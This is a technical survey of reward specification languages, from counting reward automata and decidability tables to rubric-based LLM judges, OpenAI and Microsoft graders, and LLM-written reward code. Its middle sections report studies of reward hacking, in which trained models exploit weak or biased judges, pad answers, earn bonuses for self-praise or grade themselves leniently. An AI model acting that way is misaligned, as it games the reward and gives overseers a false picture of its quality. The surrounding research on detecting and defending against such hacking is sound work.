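In one experiment, A appeared once with a number N between 1 and 10, and the agent then had to see B, C, and finally D N times. Agents with RML learned the task for all ten values. Agents with counting automata failed when N was greater than 3, because Donnelly and colleagues had defined events for A only up to 3. They chose this limit arbitrarily, and seven more events would presumably have been enough for this test, but any such list is finite. For smaller values of N, RML was slower than counting automata with reuse of experience and faster than counting automata without it.

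Another experiment compared the new system with RMLGym, an earlier system that gave the agent rewards without showing it the monitor's state, so the same move could earn different rewards for no reason the agent could see. Agents using RMLGym didn't reliably learn the task in 1,000 episodes, even with N fixed at 1, whereas agents that saw the monitor's state did.

Donnelly and colleagues also argue that RML can express conditions more compactly than a counting automaton, but a counting automaton can handle their example with one counter and a few states, for any M. In the example, the agent sees A several times and then B, after which it must go to C if it saw A fewer than M times, and to D otherwise. They conclude that a counting automaton needs about M states or counters, because it can only test whether a counter is zero. However, the automaton can add M − 1 to its counter on the first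 A and subtract 1 on each later A until the counter reaches zero. When B arrives, the counter is zero exactly when the agent has seen A at least M times. RML's clearer advantage is that it can read numbers from events that nobody listed in advance.

### Distances and unordered tasks

*Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to reward an agent for getting closer to a target. In one version, the agent receives a small reward r whenever its distance to a target falls, and a larger reward R when it arrives. With two targets in opposite corners, every move may bring the agent closer to one of them, so it could collect r forever, which is worth r/(1 − γ) with a discount factor of γ. The agent will take the shortest path only if R is larger than this. If R is 1 and γ is 0.9, for example, r must be below 0.1.

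In the second version, the reward at each step is the negative of the distance to the next target. On a 41 × 41 grid, the agent learned faster with either version than with an ordinary reward machine and shaping. With the second version, it found the shortest path to a single target, but for two and three targets in sequence it did so only after Levina and colleagues raised the final reward from 0 to 10,000 and 100,000.

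They left the reason for later work. One possible reason is that reaching the first target makes the next rewards worse. Suppose the agent is one step from the first target, the second is 20 steps beyond it, and γ is 0.9. If the agent alternates forever between one and two steps away, its discounted total is about −15. If it reaches the first target and walks straight to the second, the total is about −101. The agent does better by never finishing, unless the final reward is large enough to make up the difference.

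Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, used numeric variables more cautiously. A variable such as "boxes left to collect" can only decrease and has a fixed range, so a tool can always expand the machine into an ordinary reward machine. They excluded continuous variables because the expansion would be infinite.

A finite expansion can still be too large to use. Eight boxes have 256 possible subsets, and an agent can collect them in 40,320 orders. In the experiments, the expanded machines for more than five boxes didn't fit in memory. Levina and colleagues instead labelled each state with the subtasks that remained, merged equivalent states, and trained one policy per subtask. Eight boxes then need nine policies, one for each box and one for the delivery station. They tested this method in four environments against existing methods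 for reward machines and one for SPECTRL tasks. It was the only method that taught a simulated two-legged robot to reach four positions in any order.

### Richer conditions on a finite machine

Some researchers have kept the finite set of states and made the conditions on transitions more expressive. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) lets events be partly true, with values from 0 to 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "eventually" takes the largest value so far. If the highest value so far for "at the goal" is 0.8, "eventually at the goal" gives 0.8 instead of nothing. The machine stores these values in registers, and its size grows only linearly with the length of the formula.

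These registers hold real numbers but can't count, because they store only values that have already occurred, or 1 minus such a value. If every label had one decimal place, each register would have eleven possible values, and the machine would be an ordinary finite automaton.

In the experiments, these graded rewards did at least as well as yes-or-no rewards, and better in some environments. However, the paper's definition of the combined state leaves out the registers, even though the reward depends on them. The same combined state can therefore have different rewards, a problem RMLGym also had.

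Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, removed the need for a labelling function. Transitions in their machines test the raw state with formulas such as "x is at least 3 and x + y is less than 10". The formulas must belong to a logic in which a solver can always decide satisfiability, so a tool can check that exactly one next state is possible in every situation. Q-learning still converges, and the agents did as well as those with ordinary reward machines.

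An earlier design by Zhou and Li, also called a symbolic reward machine, allowed conditions and rewards to be any function of the whole history. Krug and Neider point out that such a design doesn't, in theory, need the machine, because a single reward function could compute every reward.

In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) took a temporal logic and removed comparisons between a variable's value now and its value at the next step, because they saw little use for them in specifying rewards. These comparisons let the full logic require that a variable go up by 1, as a counter does, and the full logic is undecidable in general. The restricted logic can still express a condition such as "within a metre of the shelf, carrying item H123, and with a load under 10 kilograms". A tool replaces each condition with a letter and builds a finite automaton, and during training a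 solver determines which letters are true.

The experiments tested the language on a simulated car in a car park and on a robot arm, with four training methods. Only a combination of two ways of reusing experience solved the hardest parking task. All four methods used the same specifications, so the results are better evidence about training than about the benefits of the richer language.

Formulas like these can replace a hand-written labelling function when the state consists of measurements such as positions and weights. They don't help much with camera images, because nobody can write a short formula over pixels that means "full cup".

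### Which checks survive

The table shows what a tool can always establish about a machine when it considers every possible sequence of events and ignores the environment:

| Machine | Does every step produce a reward? | Can any sequence earn a reward? | Do two machines always pay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite states | Always | Decidable | Decidable |
| Finite states with conditions in a decidable logic | Always | Decidable, with a solver | Decidable, with a solver |
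| One stack or one counter | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable, but the best known bound for a stack is enormous |
| Two counters, no silent transitions | Always | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Two counters, silent transitions | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The table omits inclusion, the check that a revised machine gives a reward only when the old one does. Once stacks are allowed, no tool can always check this unless one of the two machines is a finite automaton.

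RML isn't in the table because Donnelly and colleagues leave its decidability open. Their examples store one number at a time. If a definition can carry two, RML can express the same two-counter program that PDDL could:

```
L3<a, b> = if (a > 0) tick L4<a-1, b> else tick L5<a, b>;
L4<a, b> = tick L3<a, b+1>;
```

No tool could then always determine whether some sequence of events completes a specification. This would also affect the rewards. The paper's monitor returns "false" only if no continuation could satisfy the specification, and "currently false" if one still could. It would have to solve an undecidable problem to always choose correctly between them.

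A tool can run some useful checks on all these machines by ignoring the memory and examining only the finite graph of states. The graph allows every run of the real machine, and usually some impossible ones, so anything the tool rules out in the graph can't happen in the machine either. In the task with A, B and C, the only transition with a reward ends the episode, so the tool can ignore the counter and still prove that no episode earns more than 1. But it can't prove that the agent has to see A and C equally often.

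Ignoring the memory can reveal a mistake that a search of the full states would miss. Donnelly and colleagues gave agents 10 points whenever the remaining specification changed, as a sign of progress, and 100 for finishing. The number of changes was limited in their experiments, but suppose a specification counts how often the agent sees A, with no maximum. Each new A then earns another 10 points. If the agent can step off A and back on, it collects 10 points every second step, which is worth about 53 at their discount factor of 0.9. A final reward of 100 that is ten steps away is worth only about 35. A search of the full states for rewarded cycles finds nothing, because the count keeps rising and no state repeats. In the graph without the count, the mistake appears as a loop from "counting" back to itself.

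Not all recent work has adopted the extra memory. *RM-VLM* (2026), which uses reward machines with camera images, defines them with a finite set of states, and Parac and colleagues also use finite-state machines. Two papers are weak evidence of a wider preference, but there is a practical reason to prefer finite machines. When episodes have a maximum length, a finite machine can already express the reward, so counters and stacks are worth adding mainly when that machine would be too large to write or check.

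## Reward specifications that call a learned judge, since 2023

Reward machines read events such as a coffee delivery, which a program or a sensor can report. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, whose only action is to write text. A few lines of code can compare a model's answer to an arithmetic problem with the right one, but nobody can write such code for many other requests. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that rules could check the answers to only 60.3% of maths exam questions and 45.4% of exam questions from a wider range of subjects. The reference answers to their high-school maths questions averaged 53.9 words.

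Exact checks also reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that a program that compares text may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different. Their review of 58 studies includes an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct.

Developers therefore added a learned judge as an escape hatch. The judge is a trained model, usually another language model, whose verdict serves as the reward. Many developers give it a rubric, a weighted list of written criteria that it checks one by one. According to *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), grading text against criteria began as a way to evaluate models, as in Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study of language models as judges, and later became a way to train them.

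### A simple formula that calls a large model

Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old baby has a fever, and the model's answer gets these verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's verdict | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | 5 | No | 0 |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Mentions fluids | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin | −3 | No | 3 |

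A positive weight marks something the answer should contain, and a negative weight marks something it should avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which an answer earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and the absolute value of the weight of each negative criterion it avoids. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Here the answer earns 7 of 12 points, for a reward of about 0.58.

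A tool can analyse this formula completely, because four yes-or-no verdicts have only 16 combinations. It can prove that no single verdict changes the reward by more than 5/12, and that an answer can earn 7/12 without the most important advice.

The verdicts are much harder to analyse. Like a labelling function, the judge turns raw input into the few symbols that the formula uses, but it does so with a neural network that may have billions of parameters. No practical method can determine which answers the judge would accept as telling the parent to get urgent care. If answers have a maximum length, a tool could in principle try them all, but an answer of 100 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms.

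### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. To see how much of it depends on the judge, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both judges with a reference panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

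Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. They counted only newly credited criteria to separate what the model was learning in training from what it already did.

| Training judge | Rejected share, medicine | Rejected share, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
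| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score was still improving when training ended.

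Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36.0% of them, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer did not state, and in the rest it accepted too loose a match, such as a related idea. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. The panel consists of three language models, so these figures would not include errors that all three share with the training judge.

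### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the model's answers from before and after it was trained on medical questions with the strong judge. The three-model panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

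The strong judge mostly applied the rubrics correctly, but the rubrics were incomplete. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for containing something, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should mention but not every way it might mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the link between these weights and the worse answers is a correlation.

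The way a rubric adds up its criteria can also cause harm. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes medical training that raised a model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physicians' criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote over 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. In a weighted sum, easy points can make up for a missed decision, as they did here.

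The same criteria, with their wording unchanged, were put into groups, and an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. This recovered about a third of the loss. If the first three criteria in the example formed one group, the answer would earn 3/12 instead of 7/12. A fuller version that also let a serious fault cancel a group's points raised the physicians' score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

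This problem was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

A judge's error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to cause the errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that reached 72.02% on a maths test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% after normal training. In another experiment, the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

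In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict such failures. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that judges are known to accept, none containing real mathematics. For each kind, they measured how often the policy produced it before training and how often the judge accepted it. The product of these two rates is that kind's exposure.

Each training step used 256 answers. If 4% of them are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, that kind receives about 6.1 rewards per step. If another kind makes up only 0.3% of the answers and the judge accepts 90% of those, it receives about 0.7. Training may therefore reinforce answers that exploit a lesser flaw in the judge before it reinforces those that exploit the worst one.

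Lyu and colleagues carried out 36 training runs with seven judges, and in 12 of the runs the policy exploited a flaw in the judge. The flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. A judge's general accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the more accurate was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the other in one.

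Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it. When the judge accepts 20% of a group of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of about 1.9. When it accepts 64%, the advantage is about 0.7. Training therefore reinforces an accepted trick more strongly on problems that the policy can rarely solve.

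Lyu and colleagues had to seed the flaws because the original 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced worthless answers of these kinds only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, and three runs without seeding led to no exploitation. Before the other 33 runs, they fine-tuned the policy on examples, about a quarter of which were worthless answers. In six later runs, they seeded only two kinds, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure again predicted the first exploited flaw every time. This is good evidence about which flaw a policy exploits first once it produces several, but it doesn't show how often exploitation would start without seeding.

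They also tested a simple repair, a rule that rejected one kind of worthless answer. In the two runs where the rule blocked the flaw that had originally come first, exploitation started only 10 and 20 steps later, with a different flaw. Patching flaws one at a time may therefore delay exploitation only briefly, at least when the policy already produces several.

### Adding a known bias to a judge

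Wang, Hao and colleagues released the CHERRL testbed in June 2026 with their paper *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The testbed lets researchers choose the flaw in the reward. One judge scores an answer against the rubric. Another checks for a single feature, such as self-praise or a particular layout, and adds a bonus of 0.5 if the feature is present. Because CHERRL records the two scores separately, researchers can see when the policy starts giving worse answers to get the bonus.

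Wang and colleagues tested four biases on each of two sets of tasks. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because ordinary training reinforced both together. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised this to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

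They also built a detector that uses only the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores from a training run. It found all six cases and estimated when each began to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three. The detector has not yet been tested on several biases at once, which a real judge is likely to have.

### Defences tested so far

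Rubric Dropout leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't earn a reward every time. Yang and colleagues tested it by having a stronger judge grade the model throughout training. Late in training, the judge's average score for answers to science questions was up to 7 points higher with dropout than without it. Dropout slowed the decline in scores but didn't stop it, and with an 8-billion-parameter model, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. An alternative that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most did worse than no defence.

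Other researchers repair the rubric before training. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write a bad answer that satisfies every criterion, another to confirm the fault, and a third to revise the rubric to catch it. For example, if a rubric requires only the capital of France, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks until the rubric is repaired. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method covers only the attacks that the first model generates.

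Letting a policy judge itself is also risky. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model that judged its own answers, and its score for following instructions fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The model could raise its reward by judging more leniently instead of writing better answers. Adding labelled examples and a penalty for approving answers too readily prevented the drop, and the score rose to 77.0% after 100 steps.

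### What analysis can still establish

Under the rubric formula, a judge's wrong verdict on one criterion can change the reward by at most that criterion's share of the total weight. If exact checks account for 80% of the weight, all the judge's mistakes together can change the reward by at most 0.2.

But the effect on training can be much larger. Suppose eight answers to a prompt would have earned equal rewards, but a wrong verdict gives one of them an extra 0.01. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also tiny, so this answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, almost the same as if the extra reward had been 1. Gupta and Joshi mention a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this division. Small errors can also change which answer scores higher. *MetaRubric* (2026) points out that if a judge gives credit for an empty statement, an answer that omits a required action can match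 or beat one that performs it.

Error rates measured before training can support a conditional guarantee. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a simple rule from a mathematical model of GRPO. Take the share of good answers that the judge accepts and subtract the share of bad answers that it accepts. If the difference is positive, training improves the policy, and if it is negative, training makes the policy worse. Dash and colleagues measured these shares for one judge against exact rules:

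| How the judge worked | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole answer | 47.7% | 33.8% | 13.9 points |
| A separate verdict on each requirement | 87.3% | 28.3% | 59.0 points |

Splitting the task into requirements made the judge's verdicts far more informative. But the guarantee assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is good, which is false once a policy has found a trick that fools the judge. Training can tolerate many errors when they are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best score on programming tests fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 as the rate of each kind of error rose from 5% to 30%.

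Error rates also change as the policy changes, so they need to be measured again. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from stronger ones. Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine leading judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

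A hard rule can override the judge. The training system in *AgentTune* (2026) limits the score to 0.2 if an answer shares no vocabulary with the documents it is meant to draw on. Ordinary code applies this limit, so it holds whatever score the judge gives. The rule is easy to satisfy, since one shared word may be enough. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives no reward if the judge's output doesn't follow the required format.

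Other systems use a veto. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), failing one essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero, so points from easier criteria cannot make up for it. *CARE* (2026) does the same for rules meant to prevent reward hacking, but a learned verifier decides whether an answer breaks them. A tool can prove that the reward is zero whenever the verifier reports a violation, but it cannot prove that the verifier will detect a violation when one occurs.

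A veto also increases the effect of a single wrong verdict. If advising urgent care were essential in the fever example, the answer would earn 0 instead of 7/12. If the judge then wrongly decided that the answer had given this advice, the reward would rise from 0 to 1, whereas the same mistake adds 5/12 under the plain formula. Vetoes are therefore safest for conditions that ordinary code can check exactly, such as a maximum length or a required format.

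## What people who train models ask of a reward language, since 2023

Developers who use both exact checks and learned judges need a way to combine the scores. OpenAI's grader format has a small restricted language for this but also accepts Python, so it is a good case for studying what happens when developers can use either. OpenAI built the format partly for reinforcement fine-tuning, a service in which a customer supplies prompts and a grader, and OpenAI trains one of its models to score higher on that grader.

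### OpenAI's graders

OpenAI's *Graders* describes graders as JSON objects. The main types are:

- a string check, which returns 1 or 0 depending on whether, for example, the answer contains a reference text
- a text similarity grader, which measures how close the answer is to a reference
- a model grader, which asks a language model for a number and forces the result into a given range
- a Python grader, which runs any function that takes the answer and the reference data and returns a number
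- a multigrader, which combines the scores of other graders with a formula

The formula can use ordinary arithmetic and eight functions, such as `min`, `max` and `floor`. It has no loops, and a multigrader can't contain another multigrader. The Python code can do almost anything within two minutes and 2 gigabytes of memory, but it has no network access. If it fails or returns something invalid, the score is 0.

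OpenAI's restricted grader types seem to have come before its Python graders, but only by about a month. OpenAI's *Changelog* gives dates for services but not for individual grader types. It lists Evals, a service for testing models, on 1 October 2024 and reinforcement fine-tuning on 7 May 2025. OpenAI released an API that lets programs control Evals on 8 April 2025, according to *OpenAI introduces Evals API for streamlined workflow integration* (2025). An early OpenAI Java library for this API lists string checks, text similarity and a grader that asks a model to choose a label. Users were already discussing Python graders in *Fine-tuning updates*, OpenAI's launch thread for reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI still described custom graders as in beta in October 2025, according to youngju.dev (2026).

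Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, added expressive power more slowly. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)*, from July 2025, listed no Python grader, and formulas could combine only string checks and text similarity. By May 2026, its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed a Python grader and an endpoint grader, which sends each answer to a server that the customer runs.

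| Grader | OpenAI, earliest sign | Microsoft, July 2025 | Microsoft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| String check, text similarity | April 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Score from a language model | May 2025 | Yes, but not inside a formula | Yes |
| Formula over other graders | July 2025 at the latest | Yes | Yes |
| Python | May 2025 | Not listed | Yes |
| Customer's own server | Not offered | Not listed | Private preview |

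This expressiveness creep took less than a year and came entirely through escape hatches, while the formula language stayed the same. Microsoft recommends Python for customers who need the same answer to get the same score every time, which a language model can't guarantee. For endpoint graders, it mentions customers who need access to the correct answers or want to use another programming language.

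OpenAI's Python grader allows two processor cores and Microsoft's allows one, so a slow function might finish in time on OpenAI's service but not on Microsoft's. Microsoft also warns that too many errors in the code will make the whole training job fail.

Growth was uneven even within Microsoft. Its *Azure OpenAI graders*, a June 2026 page about evaluating models rather than training them, lists only label, score, string and similarity graders.

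### What a formula can prove about code

Suppose a model reads invoices and has to state the total after the word "TOTAL:". The following grader gives half the reward for the format and half for a score that Python calculates:

```
{
  "type": "multi",
  "name": "invoice",
  "graders": {
    "format": {
      "type": "string_check",
      "name": "format",
      "operation": "like",
      "input": "{{sample.output_text}}",
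      "reference": "TOTAL:"
    },
    "amount": {
      "type": "python",
      "name": "amount",
      "source": "def grade(sample, item):\n    return float(item['total'] in sample['output_text'])"
    }
  },
  "calculate_output": "0.5 * format + 0.5 * min(1, max(0, amount))"
}
```

The Python function returns 1 if the correct total appears anywhere in the answer, and 0 otherwise.

We can prove that a badly formatted answer gets at most 0.5 without reading the Python. If "TOTAL:" is missing, the string check returns 0, so the first half of the formula is 0. Whatever number the code returns, `max` and `min` keep it between 0 and 1, so the second half is between 0 and 0.5, and so is the reward. If the code crashes, its score is 0 and the limit still holds. By the same reasoning, a well-formatted answer gets at least 0.5.

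The proof depends on the clipping done by `min` and `max`. OpenAI's guide describes grades as lying between 0 and 1, but model graders are the only kind for which it explains how the system enforces a range. If a Python function could return 10, a badly formatted answer would get a score of 5 without the clipping.

| Formula | Reward for bad format | Reward for good format |
|---|---|---|
| `0.5 * format + 0.5 * amount` | No limit, if the code can return any number | No limit, if the code can return any number |
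| The same with `amount` clipped to 0–1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| `format` times the clipped `amount` | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The table also shows a possible mistake. Under the second formula, a model can earn 0.5 by writing "TOTAL:" and nothing else. The third formula prevents this, but a model that rarely gets the format right would then receive almost no reward to learn from. OpenAI advises customers to prefer scores that rise gradually as answers improve.

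Analyzing the formula cannot show that the code rewards only the correct total. If the correct total is 1250, the answer "TOTAL: 12500" earns full marks because it contains "1250". A careful reader will notice this mistake in one line of Python, but no tool can find every such mistake in arbitrary code.

Even the formula language is more powerful than it looks. Suppose three Python graders return any numbers x, y and z, and the formula is:

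```
1 - min(1, abs(x^3 + y^3 + z^3 - 42)
  + x - floor(x) + y - floor(y) + z - floor(z))
```

This gives 1 only if x, y and z are whole numbers whose cubes add up to 42. Mathematicians first found such numbers in 2019, and each has 17 digits. If scores were exact numbers of any size, a tool that could always tell whether a formula can reach 1 could also solve every equation of this kind in whole numbers, which is impossible. Helmert's result on planning with polynomial goals holds for the same reason. Real graders use numbers of limited precision, so the question is decidable in principle, and nobody is likely to write such a formula. But a designer who wanted guaranteed analysis could leave out `floor` and powers, which most users would probably not miss, and keep weighted sums with `min` and `max`, which are easy for a solver.

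### Requests for access to the outside

In OpenAI's launch thread, users asked for more access to the world outside the grader. One user had deep learning models running on a server and asked for network access, or for a grader that would call the server. OpenAI replied that it would consider outside graders for its future plans. Another user wanted to reward an agent for the final result of a long series of messages and tool calls. Nobody in the thread asked for counters or a richer formula. Counting reward automata extend a different part of the specification from the one these users found too limited.

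The ban on network access probably helped keep the formula in use. A Python grader can do most of what the simpler text graders do, and OpenAI's example of a Python grader measures text similarity. But it can't call a language model without a network, so anyone who wants to combine code with a learned judge has to use a multigrader. With an endpoint grader, the customer's server can call a judge, run code and combine the scores itself. The formula is then unnecessary, and without it the proof about bad formatting no longer applies.

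Some of this happens even without a network. A Python grader in OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies weights of 0.85 and 0.15 inside its code. The same weights would be visible to any tool if they were written as a formula.

Other providers and libraries start from code. HKU SPACE's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs* explains that customers of Amazon's equivalent service deploy a reward function on Lambda, which runs code on demand. In Gymnasium, a widely used open library for simulated environments, each environment's code calculates the reward and returns it with the agent's next observation. Hugging Face's TRL, an open library for training language models, accepts a list of Python functions or reward models and adds up their scores, with optional weights. Verifiers, a library of environments for language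 models, also combines weighted functions into a "rubric".

These weighted sums resemble OpenAI's formula, and a developer could clip every score to get the same kind of limit. But the sum is usually a convenience inside a Python program, and the functions can return any number.

### The withdrawal of OpenAI's services

OpenAI began to close both services in 2026. On 7 May, exactly a year after launching reinforcement fine-tuning, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. OpenAI also scheduled Evals to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and to shut down on 30 November.

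New reinforcement fine-tuning jobs may have become impossible earlier. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini as the only model that supports the method, and OpenAI had scheduled its shutdown for 23 October 2026.

The closure is weak evidence about the grader format. OpenAI didn't mention any problem with graders in its notices. On the day it announced the end of Evals, it also announced the end of reusable prompts and Agent Builder, a visual tool for designing agents. Neither involves rewards. Cost may have mattered more. In *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, the software vendor TensorZero tested the method on three tasks and found that it cost 100 to 700 times as much as supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Microsoft still documented graders in a June 2026 version of *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, and offered access to GPT-5 training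 by invitation.

The shutdowns do reveal a practical weakness of specifications that call a model. Unlike a string check, they depend on that model staying available. OpenAI's guide lists nine models that can be used as graders, and OpenAI plans to shut them all down by 14 January 2027. A customer who moves a grader elsewhere will have to choose another model as the judge, and it may score the same answers differently.

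### Language models that write rewards

In 2023, researchers at Nvidia and several universities introduced Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 writes reward functions in Python. GPT-4 receives the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, then writes a batch of candidate functions. Eureka trains an agent with each one and evaluates the agents with a separate, human-written score. GPT-4 then uses the results to improve the best candidate. Across 29 environments, Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of tasks.

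Text2Reward (2023) wrote reward code for simulated robots and let people correct it by describing what was wrong. DrEureka (2024) wrote reward code and also chose how to vary the simulation's physics so that the trained behaviour would work on a real robot. It trained a robot dog to balance on a yoga ball.

All three systems write unrestricted code. Because a person no longer writes the reward, the common argument that restricted languages are easier for people to write is weaker. Analysis becomes more valuable, because someone who asks for dozens of candidate functions is unlikely to read each one carefully, and the separate score catches only the mistakes it measures.

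Microsoft applied the same idea to a restricted language. In July 2025, its website could generate a JSON grader from a description, although Microsoft warned that the first few attempts might be invalid or handle the training data incorrectly. A tool can catch an invalid grader immediately, but finding errors in how a grader handles data requires testing it on real answers.

### Arguments against resistance

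Tasks vary too much for a short list of checks to cover them. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* groups early uses into writing code that has to pass tests, extracting facts from messy text, and applying complicated rules. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* describes Runloop, an early customer that checked the syntax of generated code. The 16 packages OpenAI installed for Python graders include tools for molecules, biological sequences and database queries. A restricted language that covered all of these would need a new built-in check for each field, much as Ludii needs new words for new games.

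Python is also familiar to the people who write graders, and the programs that train models are mostly written in it. Language models have seen far more Python than any formal specification language. For *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) searched for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and had only about 1,200 usable ones after cleaning.

Few tools reward people for staying within a restricted format. OpenAI let customers validate a grader and run it on a sample answer. OpenAI's *Graders* lists the errors such a run can report, including a formula that doesn't parse and Python code that fails. These checks are useful but don't establish what the grader will do with other answers. SQL users get faster queries from the optimiser, and users of reward machines can get faster training. Someone who writes a formula instead of a Python function gets no such speedup, so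 the only benefit is an analysis that hardly anyone offers. This seems the strongest of the three arguments, because it would hold even if the restricted language were pleasant to use.

### Arguments for resistance

Formal specifications used to take a long time to write. Yan and colleagues cite a case where two computer scientists took about 220 hours to write them for 50 beginner-level programs. Their own pipeline had Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce specifications for 20,000 functions, which Dafny's verifier then checked. At 4.4 hours per program, writing that many by hand would have taken 88,000 hours. The comparison favors the model, since people only spot-checked its work, but the difference in labor is still enormous.

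Models can write specifications with little effort, which helps restricted languages in particular because a tool can check what the model writes. A model can also produce long specifications that people wouldn't have the patience to write, such as a reward machine with a thousand states. Weak languages are unpleasant for people because they require repetition, but this matters less when a program does the writing, although someone still has to understand the result.

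Software can also refine specifications without a language model. AutoSpec, the tool from Ambadkar and colleagues that removes traps from a SPECTRL task, tries four repairs in order: narrowing the target or the safe area, adding a waypoint, narrowing the starting area, and adding another route to the target. It keeps a repair only if the agent then succeeds often enough.

None of these repairs can loosen a task, but the tool cannot check whether the original specification was right. It narrows a target to the part of the region around places the agent has reached. If the original target accidentally includes a spot where the agent can succeed without doing the job, and the agent has reached only that spot, the refined target could consist mostly of that spot.

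The other argument is that a restricted outer layer can confine unrestricted code without replacing it. A company could accept only multigraders that clip every Python score and give code at most half the weight. A short script could enforce this by reading the JSON. Trainers could still use Python for whatever their task needs, and reviewers would know the maximum a bug in it could add to the reward.

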